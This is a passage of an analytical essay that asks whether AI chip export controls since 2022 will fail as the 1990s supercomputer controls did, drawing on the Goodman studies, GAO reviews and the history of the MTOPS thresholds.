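# Whether AI Chip Export Controls Escape the Problems That Defeated 1990s Supercomputer Controls

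## Supercomputer controls then, AI chip controls now

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has applied them to computers since the early Cold War, and since October 2022 it has applied them to the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1990s, exporting any computer above a set performance limit required a license. Ordinary microprocessors soon exceeded the limit, and successive administrations raised it until it restricted very little. Analysts disagree about whether the AI chip controls will become similarly ineffective. Only a handful of companies make the chips, which should make the controls easier to enforce, but cheaper chips and better algorithms should weaken their effect.

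### Licenses and dual-use goods

An export license is a government's authorization for a particular sale to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses most licenses for civilian technology. A license exception falls between free export and a license. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, describes it as a standing authorization in the regulations that lets exporters ship without applying if they certify that the shipment meets the published criteria. The government can therefore loosen a control considerably by widening the exception, without repealing the control.

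Computers are dual-use products, which *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995) defines as technologies with both military and civil applications. The same machine can forecast the weather or model a warhead. Licensing officers cannot tell from the hardware which use the buyer intends, so they look at the buyer and the declared use. They also have to worry about diversion, in which an exported product reaches a user or country not authorized to have it. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount a case from the 1990s in which the United States refused several requests to ship computers to Russia for nuclear-related work. Russia then reportedly evaded the license rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial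 computing center in the same town.

States restrict computer exports because making weapons involves calculation. When the United States and Japan renegotiated their joint supercomputer controls in 1991, the White House named nuclear weapons and missiles as the particular concern, and President Bush later added codebreaking, strategic defense and anti-submarine warfare. Goodman and colleagues also listed the design of advanced conventional weapons, such as stealth aircraft, and the use of fast computers in military operations.

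How much a computer helps a nuclear weapons program depends on which country has it. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and commercial computers of the early 2000s were ample for a basic design. Fast machines matter more for later generations of smaller, more efficient warheads. Even then, simulating an explosion requires data and software derived partly from real tests, which few countries have carried out. A country with that data can use a supercomputer to test less often, or not at all, and so conceal its progress. On this account, computer controls were most useful against Russia and China, and rather little use against a state seeking its first crude bomb.

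### The supercomputer regime of the 1990s

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled the export of nearly every computer to communist countries. Personal computers made this impossible because factories in many countries produced millions of them for sale through numerous dealers. The Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them in January 1985. The remaining controls covered the fastest machines, which few firms made and few customers bought.

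Some of those firms were Japanese, so in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales. At first they kept a list of the ten or so most powerful computers by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold, defining a supercomputer as any computer rated at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more. The rating came from a formula applied to the computer's design, so officials could classify a computer without running it. However, a numerical threshold had to be kept current. By 2002 the licensing threshold for sales to China or Russia was 190,000 MTOPS.

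Licenses for computers above the limit could carry security conditions. Goodman and colleagues mention round-the-clock surveillance of the machine, software that audited its activity and restrictions on who could use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which dates from 2001 or later, called for closer scrutiny of universities, research institutions and military buyers, especially where outsiders would have full use of the machine over a network.

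From January 1996, the limit also varied by destination. The Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers by their record on weapons proliferation, their relations with the United States and the risk of diversion.

| Tier | Examples | When a sale needed a license in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
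| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons-related uses; above 7,000 MTOPS for everyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Always, with refusal the normal answer |

Tier 3 was the difficult tier because its speed limits depended on who the buyer was. Without a license, a civilian firm in China could buy a computer more than three times as fast as a Chinese military institute could. These limits worked only if American officials could tell the two kinds of buyer apart and the computer stayed where the seller had delivered it.

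The regime also depended on other countries. CoCom, the committee that had coordinated the Western allies' controls since 1949, allowed its members to block one another's sales, but it dissolved in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, each government decides for itself, and one member can make a sale that another has refused. Even with their agreement in place, the United States and Japan disagreed in 1993 about how far to raise their joint limit. The United States wanted 2,000 MTOPS, and Japan would go no higher than 1,500.

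### What an AI chip is for

The AI controls apply mainly to accelerators, chips built to do the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known is the data-center version of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed to draw images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train their systems on GPUs.

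An accelerator is of little use alone. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed beside the accelerator to feed it data quickly. With slower memory, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. The interconnect is the set of links through which a system's processors exchange data, and its speed largely determines whether a thousand chips can come close to matching one chip a thousand times as fast. A cluster is a group of separate computers or chips linked to work on one task. Clusters were already a problem for regulators in the 1990s, because a buyer could link several machines that each fell under the limit into a system that exceeded it.

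During training, an AI model learns from data by adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its behavior. Training takes more computation than any other part of a model's development, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a service with millions of users needs a great many chips. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Users need chips for inference but don't have to repeat the training, so a chip control can slow the creation of models in a country without keeping foreign models out.

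### The AI chip regime since October 2022

The present controls date from October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military applications. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's summary, says they also target China's development and upkeep of supercomputers. Restricting chipmaking goes well beyond limiting finished computers. A country that cannot buy a computer has a strong reason to build one, and the 2022 rules also covered the tools it would need to do so.

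The limits on chips use a performance measure, total processing performance, much as the supercomputer controls used MTOPS. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM and to more chipmaking equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, and notes that the rule also brought more foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction. It did so through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain items that foreign companies make with American technology. In 1984 the United States needed Japan's consent to restrict Japanese supercomputers. It now claims the power to restrict foreign chips directly, although it still needs foreign companies and governments to comply.

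The newest controls cover remote access, which means using chips in another country's data center over a network. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The controls have grown "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS issued a worldwide system of country tiers in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and has now formally withdrawn it. Congress may add more controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defense legislation. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers track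 the location of their advanced processors, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The fears behind the AI controls overlap with those of the 1990s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists more effective weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The treatment of civilian buyers has changed more. In 1996 the limit on computer performance was higher for an ordinary Chinese company than for the Chinese military. The AI rules depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese commercial laboratory faces the restriction regardless of how it says it will use the chips, although the remote-access rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Officials no longer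 have to separate civilian from military users in China, but they have to keep chips from many more buyers, some of them very rich.

### What would count as success

The question is whether AI computing is controllable where 1990s computing was not, and if so, for how long. Controllability here means how far a government and its vendors can track and restrict where a computing product goes and how it is used, at tolerable cost. The definition includes cost because a government could in principle ban the export of all electronics. Controllability is only one of three premises that Goodman and colleagues thought a workable control needs. The others are that important uses require high performance and that rivals can pursue those uses.

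An export control can succeed in three ways. It can deny a rival a capability, either entirely or in all but a badly degraded form. It can delay the rival in getting that capability. Goodman and colleagues saw a national interest in this too, in making adversaries acquire technology at "greater cost, effort, delay, and uncertainty" than Americans do. Or it can preserve a lead, so that both sides advance and one stays ahead.

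An export control can deny a rival computing, delay it, or preserve a lead over it. Suppose a control multiplies the price a rival pays for computing by *k*, and the market price of computing halves every *T* years. With a fixed budget, the rival can then afford any given amount of computing *T* × log₂ *k* years later than it otherwise would. If *k* is 4 and *T* is 2 years (numbers chosen for convenience), the delay is four years. By the end of the fourth year, the control has failed to deny the rival that amount of computing, but it has still delayed it, which may be worth a lot or nothing depending on what happens in those years. The lead can last longer, because if the two sides spend equally, the rival can buy only a quarter as much computing for as long as *k* stays at 4. Smuggling or domestic production would lower *k*, and a rival willing to spend four times as much would close the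 gap at once.

Whether controls need to deny a capability or only preserve a lead depends on the use. Simulating a nuclear blast takes the same amount of computing however fast anyone else's machines are. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the requirement at roughly 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS, and by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000. Controls can deny that kind of capability only until ordinary computers are fast enough. A lead matters more in codebreaking, because the other side can lengthen its keys, and in competition between AI developers, because a model's value depends partly on what the competitor's model can do. American aims for the AI controls include both denial and a lead. BIS wants its 2026 rule to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, which is close to denial, while The Standard describes the broader effort as one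 to maintain an edge. The same shipment figures could show that the controls failed to deny the capability but preserved the lead.

People who think AI computing can be controlled argue that training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in large data centers that use a lot of power, and that very few companies can design or make such chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that computing hardware is a far better point of control than data, algorithms or trained models, all of which people can copy.

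Those who expect AI chip controls to fail as the 1990s supercomputer controls did argue that chips will become cheaper and algorithms will need less computation for the same capability, so that hardware no government can track will eventually provide the capabilities restricted today. They expect smuggling, rented computing and China's own chip industry to make this happen sooner.

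## The 1995 and 1998 studies of what could be controlled

In 1995 the U.S. government commissioned a study of how much computing power had become impossible to keep from rival states. Goodman and colleagues gave a figure in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) that was soon out of date. Their method has lasted better because it considers a product's price, size, number of units and sales channels, which analysts can also assess for an AI chip.

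### Three months of interviews and vendor data

An interagency group chaired by the National Security Council requested the study to get advice on the supercomputer agreement with Japan before the two governments met again later in 1995. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the work, and Commerce paid for it under contract, with some support from the Carnegie Corporation and the universities involved. The authors had from late April to late July to complete it, and they warned that some errors would remain.

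Much of the information on the machines came from the companies that made them, and the rest came from published sources, including a public list of the 500 most powerful computers installed around the world. The analysis of military needs started with a Defense Department database of about 700 computing tasks, such as modeling the airflow over a missile. The database recorded which computers people were using and which they expected to need, but not the slowest computer that would have done the job, which is what matters for an export limit.

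The authors therefore interviewed people who worked on the programs, asked them to name the smallest computer that would suffice, and looked up its MTOPS rating. They had time to do this for only a small fraction of the 700. The question was also an odd one for engineers, who always wanted faster machines, and the authors cautioned that the answers might be subjective.

Designers sometimes used far more powerful computers than their work required. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS mainframe, but its senior computational scientists estimated that a 0.8-MTOPS machine would have been just enough. An export limit of 100 MTOPS would have stopped a rival from buying that mainframe, but not from doing the same calculations on a less powerful machine.

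### Three premises and two bounds

In full, the authors' three premises for a workable control are these:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computing. Without it, they are insoluble or soluble only in a severely degraded form.
2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems. A computer that can design an advanced fighter is of little use to a country that cannot build one.
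3. The hardware has features that allow effective control. This implies that the countries of concern have no source of their own outside the control regime.

There is no reason to control hardware unless it has important uses and there are capable rivals, and even then the control will work only if the hardware is controllable.

The researchers thought all three premises had held during the Cold War. To find out whether the premises still held, they looked for a range of performance in which a limit would satisfy all three.

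The bottom of that range is the lower bound of controllability, the performance level below which export limits cannot be enforced in practice. Goodman and colleagues took it to be the greater of two figures: the performance of the fastest Western computer that nobody can control, and that of the fastest computer available in the restricted countries, whether they built it or bought it elsewhere. Below this level, they argued, the extra time, effort and money that a rival must spend to get around the controls shrink quickly, so *k* in the delay formula given earlier falls toward 1.

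The upper bound lies just below the performance needed by the least demanding important application that requires more than the lower bound. If officials set the limit higher than that, they let buyers get computers for an application they could have denied them. If they set it below the lower bound, they spend money and lose credibility on a rule that buyers can evade. If no important application needs more than the lower bound, no limit is worth having.

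The 1995 study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995. It projected that the bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. At least 250 of the computers on the Top500 list exceeded the 1995 figure, so there was still plenty of hardware to control.

Most military applications were already below the bound, and many of those in weapons research and testing needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. The authors concluded that nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for controlling computers, could no longer justify the regime. But they found a group of applications starting near 7,000 MTOPS, which included developing acoustic sensors and processing certain radar images. Another group, starting near 10,000 MTOPS, included simulating nuclear blasts, for countries with test data, and forecasting weather in enough detail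 to plan military operations. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global weather model at 120-kilometer resolution, but tactical models at 45-kilometer resolution needed more than 10,000.

In 1995, any limit from about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS would have satisfied the premises. According to that year's study, choosing the top of the range would do little harm because very few applications lay inside it. The government adopted 7,000 as the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

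The study forecast that the range would soon close, with the lower bound passing the 7,000-MTOPS group of applications within about two years and the 10,000-MTOPS group by the end of the decade. After that, only more demanding applications could justify a limit. The study predicted that new ones would appear, mostly in military operations, where computers have to process sensor data as it arrives. One sonar array then in development would need at least 120,000 MTOPS.

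### What makes a computer uncontrollable

Goodman and colleagues wrote that controllability is a matter of degree, and that people who disagree about the danger of an export will also disagree about what cost is tolerable to prevent it. They named six factors on which they found general agreement.

| Factor | Why it matters | Figures in the 1995 study |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small machines are easy to move and need no special cooling, power supply or room | None |
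| Age | Owners resell old machines, and the maker loses track of them | Large resale markets exist 2–3 years after a product with a short cycle appears; one vendor said that customers removed half its machines within four years |
| Scalability | A buyer can add processors to a machine that was under the limit when it left the factory | A Silicon Graphics machine cost $128,000 with 2 processors and $1.2 million with 18 |
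| Units in the field | A vendor can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands | Companies put the point at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from about 200 to several thousand |
| Dealer network | No single company sees the whole route from factory to user | Digital Equipment Corporation sold every model through dealers and resellers, and handled only large corporate accounts itself |
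| Entry price | A cheaper basic model has a larger market | Below about $500,000, many university and corporate departments could buy on their own authority |

The Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge set the bound in mid-1995. Both were symmetric multiprocessors, in which multiple ordinary microprocessors share one memory. Customers had installed several thousand Challenge cabinets, many of them bought through third parties. Cray and Silicon Graphics were still confident that they knew where nearly all their cabinets were, but they could not know how many processors each one contained. The owner of a typical machine of this kind could switch it off, insert more processor boards and restart it without an engineer from the company. A buyer could therefore import a small model legally and expand it past the limit.

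This explains why the study predicted that the bound would climb so fast. Workstation makers had only recently begun to put several processors in one machine, and the performance of such systems had grown about a hundredfold in three years.

The 1995 study treated a new model as uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, roughly the length of a product cycle. This allowed time for customers to buy it in large numbers and for a resale market to form. A machine introduced in 1995 would therefore count as uncontrollable in 1997. The lag made short forecasts fairly safe, because the products that would set the bound two years later were already coming onto the market. But the two-year figure was approximate. The study acknowledged that vendors often made 70 to 90 percent of a workstation's lifetime sales in its first two years, and that some models might escape control after only one.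 With a one-year lag, the bound forecast for 1997, about 7,600 MTOPS, would have applied in 1996.

The restricted countries' own machines did not affect the 1995 figure. Engineers in Russia, China and India had tried to make up for weak domestic chip industries by linking many modest processors. India's Param 8600, introduced in 1992, combined 64 of them to reach a peak of 1.5 billion operations per second, or very roughly 1,500 MTOPS. Indian scientists had turned to building their own machines partly because foreign ones cost so much and partly because of export controls. The Indian weather bureau had received a Cray supercomputer in 1986, but under safeguards that kept the country's scientists from using it.

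But by 1995, uncontrollable Western multiprocessors had overtaken most, if not all, of these projects. Rival engineers were increasingly using the same commercial microprocessors as American firms, but they got technical information later and had less money for software. The authors expected them to trail by at least several months, and probably by years for the more advanced systems.

### Building blocks, clusters and better algorithms

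The authors described in advance how the controls could collapse. Any limit depends on a wide gap between the fastest computers in existence and the fastest ones that cannot be controlled. The authors wrote that this gap would close if the industry stopped building powerful machines from proprietary parts and instead assembled them from "basically uncontrollable building blocks". This was already happening. Supercomputer makers were buying the same chips used in personal computers and workstations, because only those machines sold in large enough numbers to repay the billions of dollars it cost to develop a new microprocessor.

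Better algorithms would also weaken the controls. As methods and software improve, the computation needed for a problem of fixed size only declines. Engineers do tend to use faster machines for larger problems, but a rival who only needs to solve an older problem can do so on older hardware. The authors also considered the common claim that scientists with poor computers compensate by inventing better methods. They thought this might sometimes be true, in which case American estimates of the computing a rival needs would be too high, but they had no data to test it.

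Clusters were the hardest case because a cluster of ordinary workstations, joined by a standard network and running free software, contains nothing that a government can easily control. Some participants in the debate therefore argued that the export limit should be no lower than the performance a cluster could reach. Goodman and colleagues rejected this because a cluster's actual performance falls short of its rating. The networks joining workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the interconnects inside integrated machines, both in how much data they carried and how long each message took, so processors that depended on one another's results spent their time waiting for them.

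A cluster's total MTOPS can overstate its speed on tasks such as weather forecasting. Researchers ran a forecasting model on up to 16 IBM workstations of about 40 MTOPS each, or some 640 MTOPS in total. The cluster took four times as long as a single Cray processor of 500 MTOPS, and adding machines beyond the eighth helped little. The researchers predicted that even with a network a hundred times faster, the cluster would reach only half the Cray's speed. Clusters are well suited, however, to codebreaking by trying every key, because each processor can search its own share of the keys without exchanging data with the others.

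The authors therefore based the lower bound on multiprocessors alone. A limit derived from integrated machines can safely apply to clusters with the same rating, because clusters are generally less useful, whereas a limit derived from clusters would release integrated machines that could do much more. This reasoning is sound for weather models, but it understates what a rival could do with problems that divide easily. The authors counted about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programs they examined as able to run adequately on clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers. They called for a separate study of networked systems.

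Clusters also exposed a weakness in the MTOPS measure, which had no approved way of rating them at all. The formula depends mainly on how fast a computer's processors execute instructions and on the length of the numbers they handle. Its designers left software out on purpose, so that officials could rate any machine quickly. But this implies that two computers with the same rating are equally good at everything. Goodman and colleagues listed what the rating misses:

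- the amount of memory
- the speed and delay of the interconnect
- the speed of exchanging data with outside devices
- physical size, ruggedness and reliability
- the ability to guarantee an answer by a deadline

Any of these could determine whether a computer was useful. In one NASA test, slightly more than half of a set of standard programs were too big to run on any of the agency's workstations, however fast their processors were. An Intel Paragon, a large parallel machine, sustained only 40 to 50 percent of its peak rate when processing radar images.

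As a replacement, the authors suggested a profile for each sensitive application, covering memory, interconnect and other features as well as raw speed. A computer that matched a profile would need an export license. A slower but better balanced machine might then need a license even if a faster one with too little memory did not.

### The weaker verdict of 1998

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (April 1998), a second study by members of the same team, examined whether the three premises of the first still held. It concluded that controls on computer hardware remained viable, although "much weaker than in the past". Many applications were of interest to national security, but it was hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that would suffer severely without computers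 the United States could still control.

The 1995 study suggests why so few applications passed. Stealth aircraft are important enough, but a rival trying to build one had more difficulty with advanced composite materials than with computing. In such cases, limiting computer exports does not restrict what is holding the rival back.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes a proposal for licensing officers to judge each computer by the highest performance it could reach rather than by its configuration when shipped. This would have made control easier because exporters and officials would no longer have had to worry about secret upgrades. Controllability thus depends partly on how the government writes its rules. However, vendors would have needed licenses for many small machines that their customers never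 intended to upgrade.

### The dispute with the General Accounting Office

A senator worried by cases such as the Arzamas-16 diversion had requested the review, which the auditors published in September 1998. The auditors had two main criticisms of the 1995 study, which the administration had cited repeatedly when it relaxed the limits.

One problem was that the 1995 report examined only American military uses of computers, although its assignment included the capabilities of the restricted countries. In effect, it assumed that the premise about capable rivals was true. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect information on those capabilities, and the report had recommended collecting it. The Energy Department filled part of the gap in June 1998. Its analysts judged that fast computers would help China's nuclear program most, especially under a ban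 on testing, and that India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons that May, could now make better use of machines in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

GAO's other complaint was about the lower bound itself, because it found no empirical evidence that computers below the stated levels were uncontrollable. The study had presumed that some machines would leak to countries of concern and had judged the cost of preventing this intolerable, but it had never estimated that cost. Its thresholds were vague, such as the range of 200 to several thousand units. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally enlarged an American computer, and they offered none. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers in China and Russia at 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the lower bound at more than twice that.

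The Commerce Department defended the decision to relax the limits, and much of its disagreement with GAO was over what to measure. GAO had looked for foreign availability, meaning that a restricted country can buy comparable machines from suppliers outside the United States, and found very little. American subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and Chinese, Indian and Russian machines lagged well behind. Commerce called foreign availability a Cold War concept that made little sense in a global market. It argued that a buyer does not need a foreign supplier if American machines are sold all over the world and nobody can track them.

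The study's lower bound concerns this second possibility, and some of GAO's findings support the study. The rules required exporters to report who would use each computer above 2,000 MTOPS. One company named a single intermediary although it used several resellers, and another listed "resale" as the purpose of several overseas sales. Between January 1996 and September 1997, only 77 such computers went to China, few enough for inspectors to visit. But 2,862 went to Western Europe, Japan and other countries in the least restricted tier, where foreign officials told GAO they did not enforce American rules on re-exporting unlicensed machines. GAO could not determine whether any had been re-exported improperly.

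The study team also commented on the GAO report. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of the hearing, includes GAO's answer and a response from Goodman. Harold Johnson of GAO told senators that his office had examined how the administration reached its decision and whether the information was adequate, but had not tried to determine the right limit. GAO therefore showed that the figure of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS lacked proof, but not that it was wrong.

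Expert judgment was a reasonable basis for the six factors. People who sell and service computers know how their products reach customers, so their experience is good evidence that a $128,000 machine sold through dealers is harder to track than a $10 million machine installed by its maker. Their experience is weaker evidence for any particular MTOPS figure, because a one-year change in the lag moves the bound by a year, the companies' estimates of how many units they could track differed by more than a factor of ten, and many of the companies stood to gain from a higher limit.

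Testing the number would have required checking a sample of exported machines to see how many were still where the vendor believed them to be and still had the processors they shipped with. Over three years, U.S. embassy staff made 20 visits to check on exported machines, and Commerce Department teams made another 19 in 1997. The visits normally confirmed only that a computer was present, not how the owner was using it. China refused to allow them until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed.

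## How the supercomputer limits failed, and competing explanations

One main account of why the 1990s controls failed is that microprocessors improved too quickly for any limit to last. The other is that the United States and its allies lost the will to enforce limits after the Soviet Union collapsed. The difference matters for AI chips because renewed political will could restore enforcement but could not make cheap, fast hardware scarce again.

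### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The United States raised its limit seven times in eleven years, as the record in McLoughlin and Fergusson shows.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What the figure applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer in the agreement with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (2,000 for military buyers) |
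| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in those countries (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

Dates from 1999 on are announcement dates, and some changes took effect months later. The first two figures are definitions and the rest are licensing limits, so the table shows a trend rather than the history of a single rule.

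The 2002 limit was about 970 times the 1991 limit, which means it doubled about every thirteen months on average. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 31 to 62 times the performance that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. Many of these desktops would have needed a license for sale to a Chinese company under the 1996 rules.

The limit rose 36-fold by January 1996, then stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years. Between July 1999 and January 2002 it rose another 15-fold, doubling every seven or eight months.

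By 2000, officials were setting the limit according to what manufacturers expected to sell. GAO reported that they chose 28,000 MTOPS because it was just above the rating of eight-processor computers, about 26,000 MTOPS, that the industry expected to be widely available early in 2001. The fastest mass-market microprocessor in August 2000 ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected a 6,100-MTOPS chip that autumn. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the rating of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

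Officials paid much less attention to what a rival could do with the machines. A 1997 law required the president to tell Congress about every potential military use of computers up to each new limit. The 1998 study by Goodman's team identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines above 20,000. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 and did not assess how any of them would affect American security. The Defense Department agency responsible for that part of the report said it lacked the resources to do its own review.

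### Linking machines that needed no license

Raising the limit did not address clusters. In December 2000 GAO told the Senate Armed Services Committee that controlling individual machines was ineffective, because a country could buy many computers below the limit and link them. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force. A research center in India, which was in the same restricted tier as China, had its own cluster.

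In 1995, Goodman and colleagues left clusters out of their lower bound because the networks joining the computers were so slow. GAO drew on a newer analysis by Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which found that commercial networking equipment had made effective clusters much easier to build within three years. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The necessary software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the programming. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would be much less of a problem in China and India, where skilled labor was plentiful and cheap.

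GAO's comparison of 70,000 with 28,000 MTOPS somewhat overstates the case, because both figures are theoretical ratings. Livermore estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best integrated parallel computers. If that ratio holds for machines with equal ratings, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster performed like an integrated computer rated at about 23,000 MTOPS, which a Chinese buyer could import without a license by August 2000. But a Commerce Department advisory committee had reported clusters of this size in May 1999, when the civilian limit was still 7,000 MTOPS, less than a third of the discounted figure.

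Some problems still needed an integrated machine, either because programmers could not divide them or because a commander needed the answer at once. GAO accepted that limits on such machines could still be effective if the problems were militarily important. Industry experts estimated that about 300 traditional supercomputers with specialized processors were sold each year, which is near the bottom of the range at which vendors in the 1995 study thought tracking became difficult.

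GAO also collected twelve ideas for repairing or replacing the system. The Commerce Department's advisers had examined three new ways of measuring computers, such as counting processors, but none dealt with clusters. Restricting the network equipment looked nearly impossible because factories around the world already made it cheaply. Another idea was to attach a device that monitored an exported computer and reported to the United States, but this required the buyer's cooperation, and an unsupervised buyer could tamper with the device.

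The Commerce and Defense Departments broadly agreed with GAO about clusters but declined to convene the panel of experts it recommended, saying the government was already studying the matter. When GAO asked for evidence of a comprehensive study, neither department provided any.

### Diversions and missed inspections

The government also struggled to keep track of individual machines. From 1996, exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian and therefore whether a sale needed a license. In 1997, it emerged that IBM computers had reached the Russian weapons laboratory Arzamas-16 without a license. American officials also found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military weapons research institute in Changsha. A Sun distributor in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it without a license, and it was returned to the United States in November 1997.

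Congress responded the same month by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the tier of countries that included China and Russia. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. The law also required the government to check on every such machine after delivery.

Neither requirement worked as intended. GAO reviewed 938 proposed exports to buyers the exporters believed to be civilian and found that most had gone ahead without a license. The Commerce Department had completed checks on 104 (27 percent) of the 390 computers shipped in fiscal year 1998 that required one. All 104 checks were favorable, meaning that someone had seen the computer on site and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. But nearly two-thirds of the 286 unchecked computers were in China, so the favorable results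 are weak evidence about the rest. Another check, still incomplete, had found that two computers might have gone to a military user.

Michael Garcia, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, testified that the backlog was about 700 by January 2002. Some of those computers were by then too slow to need controlling. Garcia also testified that China had refused access to advanced machines with potential military uses.

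The inspectors' main difficulty was that the Chinese government decided what they could see, and the United States kept allowing sales anyway. The number of machines doesn't explain these failures, because a few hundred computers a year is within the range vendors thought they could track.

A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox reached a harsher verdict in May 1999. The House had created the Cox Committee to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed technology to China, but its mandate also covered computers. It found that Chinese buyers had circumvented the controls and that American officials had not properly monitored them. It also reported that Chinese users were linking less powerful machines into clusters, and that private and state-owned companies were too hard to tell apart for anyone to be sure who was using a computer.

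The committee wanted the government to test whether computers proposed for export could be clustered, and to lower China's limits if it refused to cooperate with inspections. The Clinton administration agreed that it needed access to licensed machines. But it said no country would accept unannounced visits, and that inspecting every site regardless of the owner's business was wasteful. Two months after the committee's report, the administration announced the increase to 12,300 MTOPS.

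### The end of the MTOPS limits

President Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 in January 2001 and said he favored ending the computer controls because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them. He kept them because the 1997 law required it, and he recommended that his successor seek the law's repeal. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

By then the Bush administration had removed most controls on the chips themselves. From January 2003, a civilian company in China or Russia could buy general-purpose microprocessors of any speed without a license, although military buyers there still needed one. The limit on complete computers remained but affected little trade. American firms exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, while license applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totaled $35 million in fiscal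 year 2004.

In December 2005, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, the rate at which a computer adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more, adjusted for the type of processor. It is measured in weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion such operations per second. The United States adopted the measure in 2006, and its control list still has an entry that uses it. The rating excludes arithmetic on shorter numbers, which makes up most of the arithmetic AI chips perform.

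### Technology or politics

Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, attributes the relaxation mainly to politics. During the Cold War, American governments had a reason for refusing sales that everyone understood, which was to contain the Soviet Union. After 1991, preventing the spread of weapons and promoting exports were both official goals, and neither took precedence.

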